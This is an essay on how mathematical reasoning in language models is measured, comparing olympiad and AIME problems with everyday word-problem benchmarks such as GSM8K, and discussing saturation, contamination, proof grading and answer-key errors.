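# Competition Problems and Everyday Problems as Tests of Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models

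## What the competition tests and the everyday tests contain

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer system that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Developers use mathematics problems to show how well these models reason. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, points out that mathematics suits this purpose because a solution is correct only if every step is correct, and because a program can check many answers without a human judge. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking them, and its scores let outsiders compare models.

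A competition problem is written for a mathematics contest. Solving it requires only school mathematics, but finding the solution takes ingenuity. An everyday-level problem is the kind people meet in school up to about age 15, or in ordinary life and work, and routine methods solve it. Developers have given the most prominence to two contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Some critics of this emphasis hold that people who rely on a model need it to get ordinary problems right every time. Others hold that contest results reveal little about a model's ability in research mathematics. All of them can agree on what the tests contain and what models have scored.

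### Grade-school word problems

The best-known everyday-level benchmark is GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has 8,500 problems written by people, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve each of them in two to eight steps. In one that Skuse reproduces, Ali's school has a single class with room for 120 students, and John's school has two classes, each with an eighth of that capacity. How many students can the two schools hold together? Each of John's classes holds $120/8 = 15$, the two hold 30, and the total is 150. The problem requires careful reading but no clever idea. A solver who forgets that John's school has two classes will answer 135.

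This is a final-answer problem, so the mark depends only on the short answer, usually a number. Such marking is easy, but a model that reaches 150 by bad reasoning gets full credit, and a model that answers correctly loses a point if the answer key is wrong. A label error is a wrong reference answer or a question too flawed to have one right answer. Researchers have since published cleaned versions of several everyday-level tests.

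The deans' problem is also a standard word problem, which can be solved by applying arithmetic to the given numbers. A problematic word problem also requires the solver to consider what is realistic in the situation. If 50 guests need taxis that seat four, division gives 12.5, but the host has to order 13.

### The AIME

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as part of a series of contests. About 300,000 students a year, from more than 6,000 schools and learning centres, enter the first round, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO*. The MAA invites the top scorers to the AIME. *AIME*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, gives the cutoff as the top 5% on the AMC 12, one of the first-round papers. Students who do well on the AIME can go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

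Contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions, which get progressively harder. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA sets two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, for a total of 30 questions. The median contestant has historically solved four to six of the 15.

The first question of AIME I in 2025 asked for the sum of all whole-number bases $b$ greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$, "17" means $b + 7$ and "97" means $9b + 7$. Since $9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56$, the number $b + 7$ has to divide 56. It is also greater than 16, which leaves only 28 and 56, so $b$ is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. A fifteen-year-old knows all the mathematics in that solution, but even this question, in the easiest slot on the paper, takes some ingenuity to rewrite $9b + 7$ in a useful form.

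Each question has a thousand possible answers, so blind guessing almost never works, and a program can do the marking. The drawback is the small number of questions. On the 30 questions of 2026, UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* (2026) recorded 76.7% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, with a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. The usual margin of two standard errors runs from about 61% to 92%. Vals AI tried to steady its own figures by running every model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 papers and averaging the results. This average is a single-attempt accuracy (pass@1 in the technical literature), which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on one try. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on a model's score, but the sample is still only 60 questions.

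### The IMO

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 and is the world championship in mathematics for school students. According to the IMO, more than 100 countries send teams of up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. Contestants sit one paper on each of two days, with four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum score of 42.

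These are proof problems: the marks go to the full written argument. The difference from the AIME shows in the opening problem of the 2024 olympiad. Contestants had to find every real number $\alpha$ for which the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$, whatever positive whole number $n$ may be. The brackets mean rounding down. A few trials suggest the answer, which is the even integers, and on a final-answer test the work could stop there. At the IMO the contestant still has nearly everything to do.

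Even integers work, because the sum is then $n$ times the integer $\frac{\alpha}{2}(n+1)$. Adding an even integer to $\alpha$ changes the sum by a multiple of $n$, so to rule out all other values it is enough to consider $-1 < \alpha \le 1$ and show that only 0 works.

- If $\alpha = 1$, then $n = 2$ gives a sum of 3, which is odd.
- If $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, take the first $n$ for which $n\alpha$ reaches 1. Every earlier term is 0 and the last is 1, and no $n$ above 1 divides 1.
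- If $\alpha$ lies between $-1$ and 0, take the first $n$ for which $n\alpha$ falls below $-1$. The earlier terms are all $-1$ and the last is $-2$, for a total of $-(n+1)$, which again no $n$ above 1 divides.

A contestant who forgot the negative case would have the right answer but an incomplete proof. Before the exam, the organisers fix a marking scheme that sets the points for typical kinds of partial progress. Coordinators from the host country and the leaders of each team then go through the scripts to decide the marks. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (2025) describes this review from experience as a coordinator at both olympiads.

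Medals depend on rank. Under the rules reproduced in the Mathematical Olympiad Foundation of Japan's *IMO regulation*, the number of medals must not exceed half the number of contestants unless two thirds of the jury agree, and gold, silver and bronze must be roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. A contestant without a medal who solves one problem completely receives an honourable mention. The principle goes back at least to 1984, according to *IMO medal boundaries*. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in ten or twelve, and the score needed depends on how the others did. In 2026 gold required 29 points. On the US team, the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) records that 26 points earned a silver medal and 90th place, and 21 points a bronze and 205th. When a company reports a "gold-medal" score for a model, it means that the model's points on the six problems would have put it in roughly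 the top tenth of that year's teenage contestants.

### A common scale of difficulty

Epoch AI, which researches progress in AI, has placed the contests on one ten-point difficulty scale. It combined ratings from the Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for competitions, with Evan Chen's Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which rates individual USAMO and IMO problems.

| Rating | Problems |
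|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary middle- and high-school word problems (left out of the analysis) |
| 2 | AIME questions 1–3 |
| 3 | AIME questions 4–6 |
| 4 | AIME questions 7–10 |
| 5 | AIME questions 11–13 |
| 6 | AIME questions 14–15 |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO problems, MOHS 5–15 |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO problems, MOHS 20–35 |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO problems, MOHS 40–50 |
| 10 | Historically hard problems, too hard even for the hardest contests (left out) |

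GSM8K would sit at rating 1, which Epoch left out because it took its data from competitions, and no actively evaluated competition covers ordinary school word problems. The omission is not evidence that models had mastered that level, and Epoch's chart doesn't show whether a model that handles rating 5 also handles rating 1.

In Epoch's 2025 results, publicly available models scored above 95% at every level it covered up to rating 5. At rating 6, where Epoch had only four AIME questions, the best of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 69% but solved every question at least once in four tries. Epoch attributed the shortfall to a lack of reliability rather than capability. A model's capability frontier is the hardest set of tasks it can do at least sometimes, and its reliability frontier is the hardest set it does consistently without error. GPT-5's reliability frontier was near rating 5,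 if 95% counts as consistent, and its capability frontier was higher. Unreleased models from Google and OpenAI had solved the two IMO problems at rating 8. No model had solved any problem at rating 9, though Epoch had only three problems at that level.

### How the measure moved from GSM8K to the IMO

Automatic tests of school mathematics are slightly older than GSM8K. In 2019, Google DeepMind released its Mathematics Dataset, more than 100 million short questions generated by a program, many of them plain arithmetic on long decimals. GSM8K and MATH followed in 2021. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built MATH from 12,500 high-school competition problems, beginning the shift away from everyday problems.

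One of the MATH problems that Skuse prints runs as follows. Find all $p$ such that, for every $q > 0$,

$$\frac{3(pq^2 + p^2q + 3q^2 + 3pq)}{p + q} > 2p^2q.$$

The numerator factors into $3q(p+q)(p+3)$. Cancelling common factors reduces the condition to $3(p+3) > 2p^2$, which holds for $p$ between $-1.5$ and 3. The answer key gives only $0 \le p < 3$, because a negative $p$ makes the denominator zero when $q = -p$, which a solver can miss even after doing all the algebra correctly.

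When MATH appeared, the best models scored about 5% on it, and a computer science PhD student scored about 40%. GPT-4 later scored 92% on GSM8K, and in 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. Both tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI gave this as its reason for reporting AIME results when it introduced o1 in September 2024. Models still had plenty of room to improve on the AIME. In Vals AI's runs, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14% and o1 scored 71%.

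The IMO had been a declared goal for longer. In 2019 a group of computer scientists and mathematicians announced the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that could win a gold medal. The AI would receive the problems and return its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. Google DeepMind's first serious result followed that plan closely. At the 2024 olympiad its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, after experts had translated them into formal language by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a score of 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached. The systems took up to three days, so they did not work under contest conditions.

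In July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI described the sequence of benchmarks by how long a top human needs per problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes his figures, which are about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. The last two are close to the time the exams allow, which is 12 minutes a question on the AIME and 90 minutes a problem at the IMO. This ranks the benchmarks by effort, but it doesn't show whether a model that can solve the problems in one benchmark can still reliably solve those in the easier ones.

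### The scores of 2025 and 2026

On the 2025 olympiad problems, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported scores of 35 out of 42, with five problems fully solved and the sixth failed. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO coordinators had graded its solutions and that the olympiad's president had confirmed the score. OpenAI did not enter, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). It ran its model on the same problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet or other tools. Three former IMO medallists then graded the proofs, as a participant noted in the Lean community's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025). Both models worked in ordinary language. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that, even for the official entry, the organisers could not confirm how much computing power had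 been used or whether people had helped. That year 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, and five had full marks.

The AIME was the first to saturate. Vals AI has archived its AIME test and no longer runs new models on it. In its table of 16 April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, or about one wrong answer in 60 questions. Twenty-seven entries scored above 90%, and the first and twelfth were less than two questions apart.

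Old AIME papers are also on the web, so a model's training data may contain the test problems or close copies of them, which is known as contamination. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 88.75% on the 2024 and 2025 papers in Vals AI's runs and 40% on the 2026 papers in the UK AI Security Institute's runs. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but so could a difference in how much reasoning each tester let the model do before it answered, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

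Several systems got full marks at the July 2026 IMO, and press reports differ on which came first. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, or Xiaohongshu. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, a report from the news agency AFP, named both RedNote and Huawei as the first to announce full marks. RedNote itself claimed that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging, which is a narrower claim than Chen's headline. The company said it had submitted its solutions to the olympiad's organisers for grading. AFP reports Huawei's announcement about its system, Celia, but names no grader. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

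Other perfect scores came from outside the official process. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's own test of Claude Opus 5. The model worked without tools and without a scaffold, a program that makes a model produce, check and choose among several attempts. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each 7 points. The 24 accepted solutions are better evidence of reliability than a single perfect paper, which could be partly luck. One solution needed a second run with less reasoning because the first had reached the limit on output length.

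Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports the scores and costs from a less strict test. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models, had other AI models grade the proofs blind, and kept each model's best score on each problem over several attempts. This procedure measures capability but gives little information about reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for about three dollars, and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for about 17 dollars. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35, although Das had given it full marks and picking the best of several attempts can only raise a score. The seven-point difference must come from the set-up or the grading, which is a reason to be cautious when comparing IMO scores from different testers.

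Further down Cline's list, olympiad scores still varied between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, enough for gold, at a cost of 12 cents. GLM 5.2 scored 21, and the small Qwen 3.6 35B scored 16, the same as the median human contestant.

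## The case for olympiad problems as the standard

Language models already score near the maximum on GSM8K, MATH and the AIME. Developers therefore need harder problems, such as those from olympiads, to tell whether a new model reasons better than the last one.

### The argument

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the case for olympiad problems at length in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, and built a set of tests, IMO-Bench, on it. They write that models score highly on older tests, and that the problems in those tests often rely on a limited range of techniques and do not always need deep reasoning over many steps. IMO problems demand long, rigorous arguments and considerable novelty, so memorizing a formula is not enough. Alexander Wei of OpenAI gave much the same reason in July 2025, saying that the IMO calls for "a new level of sustained creative thinking"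 (quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*).

One example is a problem that Luong and colleagues adapted from the 1994 USAMO. In a circle of 101 numbered stones, stone 101 is blue, the other odd-numbered stones are white, and the even-numbered stones are red. Each move repaints one stone, and two neighbours may never share a colour. Can a series of moves swap all the reds and whites and leave stone 101 as the only blue one?

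The solver has to find a quantity that no move can change, because there are too many colourings to search by trying out moves. One such quantity is the number of places, going round the circle in order, where white follows blue, minus the number where blue follows white. With three colours, a stone can change colour only when its two neighbours match, since two different neighbours would rule out every colour but its current one. A stone between matching neighbours adds nothing to the difference, because any blue-to-white step on one side of it cancels a white-to-blue step on the other. So the difference never changes. It starts at 1, since white stone 1 follows blue stone 101, and it would be $-1$ in the target colouring, so the swap is impossible.

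The solution uses nothing harder than counting, and Luong and colleagues rate the problem below IMO level. None of the models they tested in 2025 found a useful quantity of this kind.

The other premises concern the contests themselves. Markers can find bad reasoning in a proof that a right answer alone would not reveal. Organisers write new problems every year and check them for originality. Strong students sit the same papers, so model scores can be compared with theirs. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that relies on all these features to test models on contests as they take place. On the 2025 AIME, the top 1% of contestants scored 84.4% and GPT-5 scored 95.0%. On the harder Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the figures were 66.8% and 88.3%.

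A hard test also gives developers a target. Luong and colleagues say that IMO-Bench played a crucial role in building the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold standard in 2025, and they ran their automatic proof grader on 170 internal systems from that effort. But Balunovic and colleagues count choosing between models by their benchmark scores as a form of contamination, and by that definition that system's scores on IMO-Bench are not independent measurements. Its 35 points at the 2025 olympiad are better evidence that aiming at a hard target worked, because the olympiad problems did not exist while Google was choosing between models.

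### How IMO-Bench works

The largest part of IMO-Bench graded only on final answers has 400 problems from past olympiads, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Thirty are below IMO level, 129 match the easiest problems on an IMO paper, 126 the middle ones and 115 the hardest.

Models may have seen the originals in training, so experts, sometimes with the help of language models, altered the problems. One original, from the 2017 Austrian olympiad, asks for the largest value of $x+y+z$ when $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive and

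$$16xyz = (x+y)^2(x+z)^2.$$

The key is the identity $(x+y)(x+z) = x(x+y+z) + yz$. A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the right-hand side of the condition is at least $4xyz(x+y+z)$. Therefore $x+y+z$ is at most 4, and it can equal 4.

In the altered version, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides of a triangle, with

$$a^2b^2 = 2(a+b-c)(b+c-a)(c+a-b),$$

and the question is how large $a+b+c$ can be. Writing $x$, $y$ and $z$ for the three brackets turns the condition into $32xyz = (x+y)^2(x+z)^2$, and $a+b+c$ equals $x+y+z$. The same argument now gives 8. A model that recited the old answer would be wrong, while a model that understood the method would only have to see through the disguise.

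Other changes were simpler. The experts renamed points in geometry problems, replaced a general $n$ with a specific number, or added irrelevant material, such as a set of 50 random integers. They also rewrote questions whose answers were easy to guess or hard to mark. The answer to one original question was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many such numbers there are from 2 to 2,000, and the answer is 1,009 (999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2). Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human graders on 791 of 800 sample answers.

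The 60 proof problems are divided into two sets of 30. The basic set ranges in difficulty from below IMO level to the middle of an IMO paper. The advanced set makes up five complete olympiads, with 18 new problems by IMO medallists, six altered from the 2024 IMO and six taken unchanged from the 2025 USAMO. Human experts marked every proof out of 7. Their guidelines suggest 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for real but partial progress and 0 for anything else, though the experts could award any whole number. The gap between 6 and 1 resembles the pattern of marks at human olympiads, where most scripts earn either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2.

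The last part is a collection of 1,000 model-written solutions with expert marks. It tests whether a model can grade a proof, a skill that would make proof problems much cheaper to use.

### What marking the proofs adds

GPT-5 got 65.6% of the final answers right but earned only 20.0% of the marks on the advanced proofs. The IMO-gold version of Gemini Deep Think got 80.0% of the final answers right and earned 65.7% of the marks on the advanced proofs. Luong and colleagues collected these results between July and September 2025.

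| Model (2025) | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

On answers alone, Grok 4 was slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. On advanced proofs it earned half as many marks.

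Part of GPT-5's 45-point gap comes from differences between the two problem sets, so bad reasoning behind right answers doesn't account for all of it. The advanced proofs are harder on average than the final-answer problems. The basic proofs make a fairer comparison, because that set leaves out the hardest IMO level while the final-answer set includes 115 problems from it. GPT-5 scored 59.0% on the basic proofs, not far below its final-answer score. But o4-mini fell from 67.9% on final answers to 37.6% on basic proofs, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 60.8% to 29.0%. The basic proof problems were if anything easier, so difficulty can't explain those two drops. The most likely reason is that the models had to write proofs.

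In one problem, OpenAI's o3 had to find all strictly increasing functions $g$ that take every real value and satisfy $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. It tried $g(x) = ax + b$, which gives $a^2 = a + 20$ and $ab = 0$, so $a$ is 5 or $-4$ and $b$ is 0. Only $a = 5$ makes the function increasing, and o3 declared $g(x) = 5x$ to be the unique solution. This is correct, so the solution would pass if only the final answer were marked. But o3 had checked only functions of the form $ax + b$, and the whole difficulty lies in ruling out all others, so the solution would earn little or nothing at an olympiad.

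MathArena's tests support the same conclusion. GPT-5 had scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME but earned 38% of the marks on that year's IMO problems, the highest score among six publicly available models. Each model generated 32 attempts at a problem and chose one to submit by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament. One of the human graders looked through some of the raw attempts and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection.

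The drawback of proof problems is that they are hard to mark. In the 2025 tests of Luong and colleagues, the most accurate grader given only the problem and the solution was o3, which chose the correct one of four grades for only 54.0% of solutions. An automatic grader that also had a reference solution and marking guidelines did better. Its average scores for different models over 30 problems had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages, where 1 would be perfect. But it still made serious mistakes on individual proofs. It passed an argument that relied on inferring $B \ge C$ from $A \ge B$ and $A \ge C$, and it rejected an unusual solution that a human marked 6 out of 7.

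Model graders still did not match experts a year later. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct USAMO solutions to make 48 scripts. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of them and were within a point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other, by the study's measures. Grading errors can matter at the medal boundary. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system from Nvidia's Nemotron series and reports that model graders gave its 2026 olympiad proofs about 32 points. The official graders gave them 30, and gold required 29.

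### The scores since 2025

When IMO-Bench appeared, its advanced proof problems seemed too hard for most models. In late November 2025, GPT-5 Pro had the highest score of any non-Google model on Luong and colleagues' leaderboard, at 28.6%. Later scores were much higher. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists expert-marked scores from March of 76.7% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 91.9% for Aletheia, an unreleased Google DeepMind system. By June, Doroshenko (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 71.9% and GPT-5.5 Pro at 88.1% in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

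Scores on final-answer problems have also risen. LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench*, which collects developers' own figures, ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max second in June 2026 with 89.8%. MathArena gathered the hardest final-answer problems from the 2025 contests into a set called Apex. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025* lists GPT-5.2 at 13.5% on this set and GPT-5.5 at 80.2%.

After the perfect IMO scores of July 2026, the argument from saturation also counts against the olympiad, at least for the best models. Balunovic and colleagues warned in 2025 that final-answer contests might saturate as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that MathArena has since retired all its competition tests, including proof contests, because of saturation and contamination. It now draws its problems from new research papers.

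Olympiad problems still distinguish between models below the top tier, so they remained useful in 2026 for choosing among cheaper models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 IMO in which a proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if it left out any essential step. Only Claude Fable 5 completed the exam. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs.

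### How new the problems are

Olympiad problems can test fresh thinking only if models have not seen them before. MathArena ran models within hours or days of a contest, before developers could train on the problems, and flagged any model released after the contest. Each model answered every question four times, and its score was the average.

Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Because one exam might have been easier, they used human results to correct for difficulty, treating the scores that earned the same rank in each year as equivalent. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than this correction predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The correction assumes that an exam that is harder for people is harder for models by the same amount, which may not be true.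 But the discrepancy was much smaller on the less famous HMMT, as one would expect if the AIME problems had appeared in more training data.

A new exam can also contain old problems. Using an AI research tool, Balunovic and colleagues found close analogues online for eight of the 30 questions on the 2025 AIME. The opening question, about number bases, amounts to asking when $b+7$ divides $9b+7$, which someone had already asked on Quora. Each of the eight was among the first ten questions on its exam, and the researchers judged that these matches made no difference to the overall results. That seems fair for the strongest models, which would have solved such questions anyway. Balunovic and colleagues found one analogue for the HMMT.

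Altering a problem is another way to detect memorised answers. When Luong and colleagues gave five models both versions of their 400 problems, every model did slightly worse on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.8 percentage points, Grok 4 lost 1.9, o3 lost 2.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini lost 3.5 each. Even these drops may overstate the role of memory, since irrelevant details and disguises make a problem harder for a solver who has never seen it. In number theory, three of the five models did slightly better on the altered versions. So recalled answers explain little of these scores. The test doesn't rule out recalled methods, though, because, as Balunovic and colleagues point out, a changed problem still calls for the same line of reasoning, and a model that has learned the original solution keeps most of its advantage.

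Problems written from scratch are a stricter check. On the advanced proofs, the heavy version of Grok 4 scored 76.2% on the 2025 USAMO, which had been public for months, but 11.1% on the 18 new problems. It gave no response to three of the 18, but excluding those raises its score only to about 13%. Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0% on the USAMO and 61.1% on the new problems, and GPT-5 scored 19.0% and 15.9%, so the new problems were not much harder. Luong and colleagues suspect that some models were overfitted to known contests.

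An, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AMO-Bench*, took this approach further. They commissioned 50 original problems, had at least three experts review each one, and searched existing datasets and the web for anything similar. One asks for the smallest possible sum of 2,024 positive numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{2024}$ when $x_k + x_m \ge km$ for every pair $k < m$. Pairing neighbours shows that the sum is at least

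$$1\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 4 + \dots + 2023\cdot 2024 = 1{,}382{,}935{,}444.$$

That is the answer, but a proof must also show that some choice of numbers reaches it. The choice $x_k = \frac{k^2}{2} - \frac14$ works, because $x_k + x_m - km$ is then $\frac{(k-m)^2 - 1}{2}$, which is never negative and is zero for neighbours. AMO-Bench gives full credit without this step. An and colleagues chose final answers so that marking would not need experts, but in doing so they gave up one of the main advantages that Luong and colleagues see in olympiad problems.

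In October 2025 the best model on AMO-Bench, GPT-5, averaged 52.4% over 32 attempts per problem, when leading models already scored above 90% on the AIME. The score is low partly because An and colleagues kept a problem only if at least two advanced models had failed to solve it three times out of three. The result is good evidence that there were hard new problems models could not solve reliably, but it doesn't measure how models do on a typical olympiad problem.

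*Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) took unfamiliar problems from printed Chinese magazines and textbooks. To test for leakage, the researchers had small models continue the text of each problem from several points, then did the same with reworded copies. A model that has seen the original should do better on the original wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap on the English versions was 17.6%, compared with 38.8% for a set drawn largely from well-known contests. Printed sources seem to reduce the risk of leakage but not eliminate it.

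All these remedies gradually lose their effect once the problems are public. Luong and colleagues expected IMO-Bench to end up in training data, so memorization may explain part of the rise from 28.6% to 88.1% on its advanced proofs. The 2026 olympiad is safer evidence because its problems came out after the models in the AutoFyn test had finished training. It is reasonable to assume that contest problems are new to a model tested within days of their release, but that assumption weakens with each month the problems are online.

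### From hard problems to easy ones

The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that whoever can solve hard problems can solve easy ones. Without this assumption, an olympiad score measures only skill at olympiad problems and gives no assurance that a model can work out a restaurant bill or a medicine dose.

The premise is reasonable for human contestants, who learned school mathematics and got through easier rounds before reaching the IMO. A language model has no such history, and its training doesn't guarantee that it masters problems in the same order. Luong and colleagues assume a similar order in the design of IMO-Bench, since they say that strong results on the basic proofs justify moving on to the advanced ones.

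Every model failed the problem of the 101 stones, which is in IMO-Bench's basic set and below IMO level, even though one of them earned 65.7% on the advanced set. This is only a small warning, because it is a single competition problem and not evidence about everyday arithmetic. Neither IMO-Bench nor MathArena includes everyday-level problems, and in 2025 Balunovic and colleagues left out even the Kangaroo, an easier school contest, because models had already saturated it.

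## The case for everyday-level tests

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) argues that researchers are wrong to set a test aside, as they commonly do, once models have saturated it. A model that scores 95% on school word problems still misses one in twenty, and Vendrow et al. wanted to know whether the test or the model was at fault.

### The argument

The case for everyday-level tests is based on the needs of people who use models in healthcare, finance, insurance or law, where a mistake in an ordinary task can do serious damage. One example is a 2024 tribunal case against Air Canada, in which a model's mistake led to legal liability. There are no figures given on what people ask models to do, so the premise that users mostly need ordinary tasks done without error rests on examples.

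Researchers build a test on which the best models score below 50%, and scores rise until they level off, often at 90 to 95%. Researchers then call the test saturated, attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions, and move on to a harder test. GSM8K scores rose from about 34% in 2021 to 96.8%, and scores on SVAMP, another set of school word problems from the same year, rose from 43.8% to 93.7%. Some developers then stopped reporting GSM8K scores for new models. Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't prevent this. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K in difficulty and checked the questions in three stages, but it listed the GSM1k leaderboard as deprecated as of January 2025.

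Vendrow and colleagues probably overstate the case when they conclude that developers have little reason to remove the last errors because nobody is watching the score by then. Customers notice wrong answers whether or not a benchmark records them, and the researchers' own results show that more capable models also make fewer simple mistakes. But they found a wide gap between capability and reliability, and larger models did not seem to close it.

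A hard test can show the most difficult problems a model can solve, but it leaves out the easier problems where the model stops being reliable. Small error rates on those easier problems matter when a model has many users. If a model gets 0.5% of routine requests wrong, a million requests produce 5,000 wrong answers. If a job takes 20 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of error, and any error spoils the result, nearly one job in ten fails.

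An error rate of 0.5% is also hard to detect. On a test of 300 questions, that is one or two wrong answers, and a few faulty questions can hide them.

### How to clean a test

Vendrow and colleagues therefore set out to make "platinum benchmarks", tests with so few label errors that a score of 100% is possible. They took fifteen saturated tests, six in mathematics and the rest in logic, reading, tables, common sense and images, and drew random samples from the larger ones. They then cleaned the questions in three steps.

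1. Several leading models answer every question.
2. People inspect each question on which at least one model disagrees with the answer key.
3. If the key is wrong, they correct it. If the question is contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, they remove it. If both are sound, the question stays and the model has made a real error.

In one SVAMP question, 28 cookies are divided equally among 14 bags, and the solver must find the number of bags. The answer key gave 2, the number of cookies in each bag, so the researchers changed it to 14. A GSM8K question could not be repaired because it gives two different numbers of stalls. It begins with ten stalls of 20 cows each, then has a farmer divide 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls", and asks how many cows are in eight of them. If there are ten stalls, each gets four new cows and the answer is $8 \times 24 = 192$, but if there are twenty,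 each gets two and the answer is $8 \times 22 = 176$.

This method saves a lot of labour, because people read only the disputed questions. It misses any bad question on which every model gives the answer in the key, so the error counts are lower bounds. Such a question doesn't lower the original models' scores, but a later model could read it differently and lose a point.

The researchers sampled 300 questions from GSM8K, removed 26, and corrected the answer to one, leaving 274. That makes 27 flawed questions, or 9%, but the paper's text gives the error rate as 5% and doesn't explain the difference. The 5% may come from an earlier or narrower count. The 9% figure is more credible because it is close to the result of a later cleaning of the whole test set. To make GSM8K-Platinum, the same group corrected wrong answers and removed poorly written questions, most of them ambiguous, according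 to *SWI* (2025). They kept 1,209 of 1,319 questions, removing 8.3%.

Other checks have found fewer flaws. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the answer key for 1,000 GSM8K questions with the answers of a single model, OpenAI's o3, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2% in all. The checks differ mostly in how many ambiguous questions they found. A strong model often guesses what the writer of an ambiguous question meant, and a check based on one model's disagreements with the key then misses that question. Vendrow and colleagues also removed questions that only one of several models got wrong.

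The scores fit this explanation. The average model made 10.1 errors on the original 300 GSM8K questions and 5.2 on the cleaned set. So only about five of its errors came from the 27 flawed questions, and it matched the answer key on the rest of those. The effect of cleaning varied widely between tests. On SVAMP, average errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent failures were faults in the test. On a set of high-school questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the average fell only from 20.5 to 19.5.

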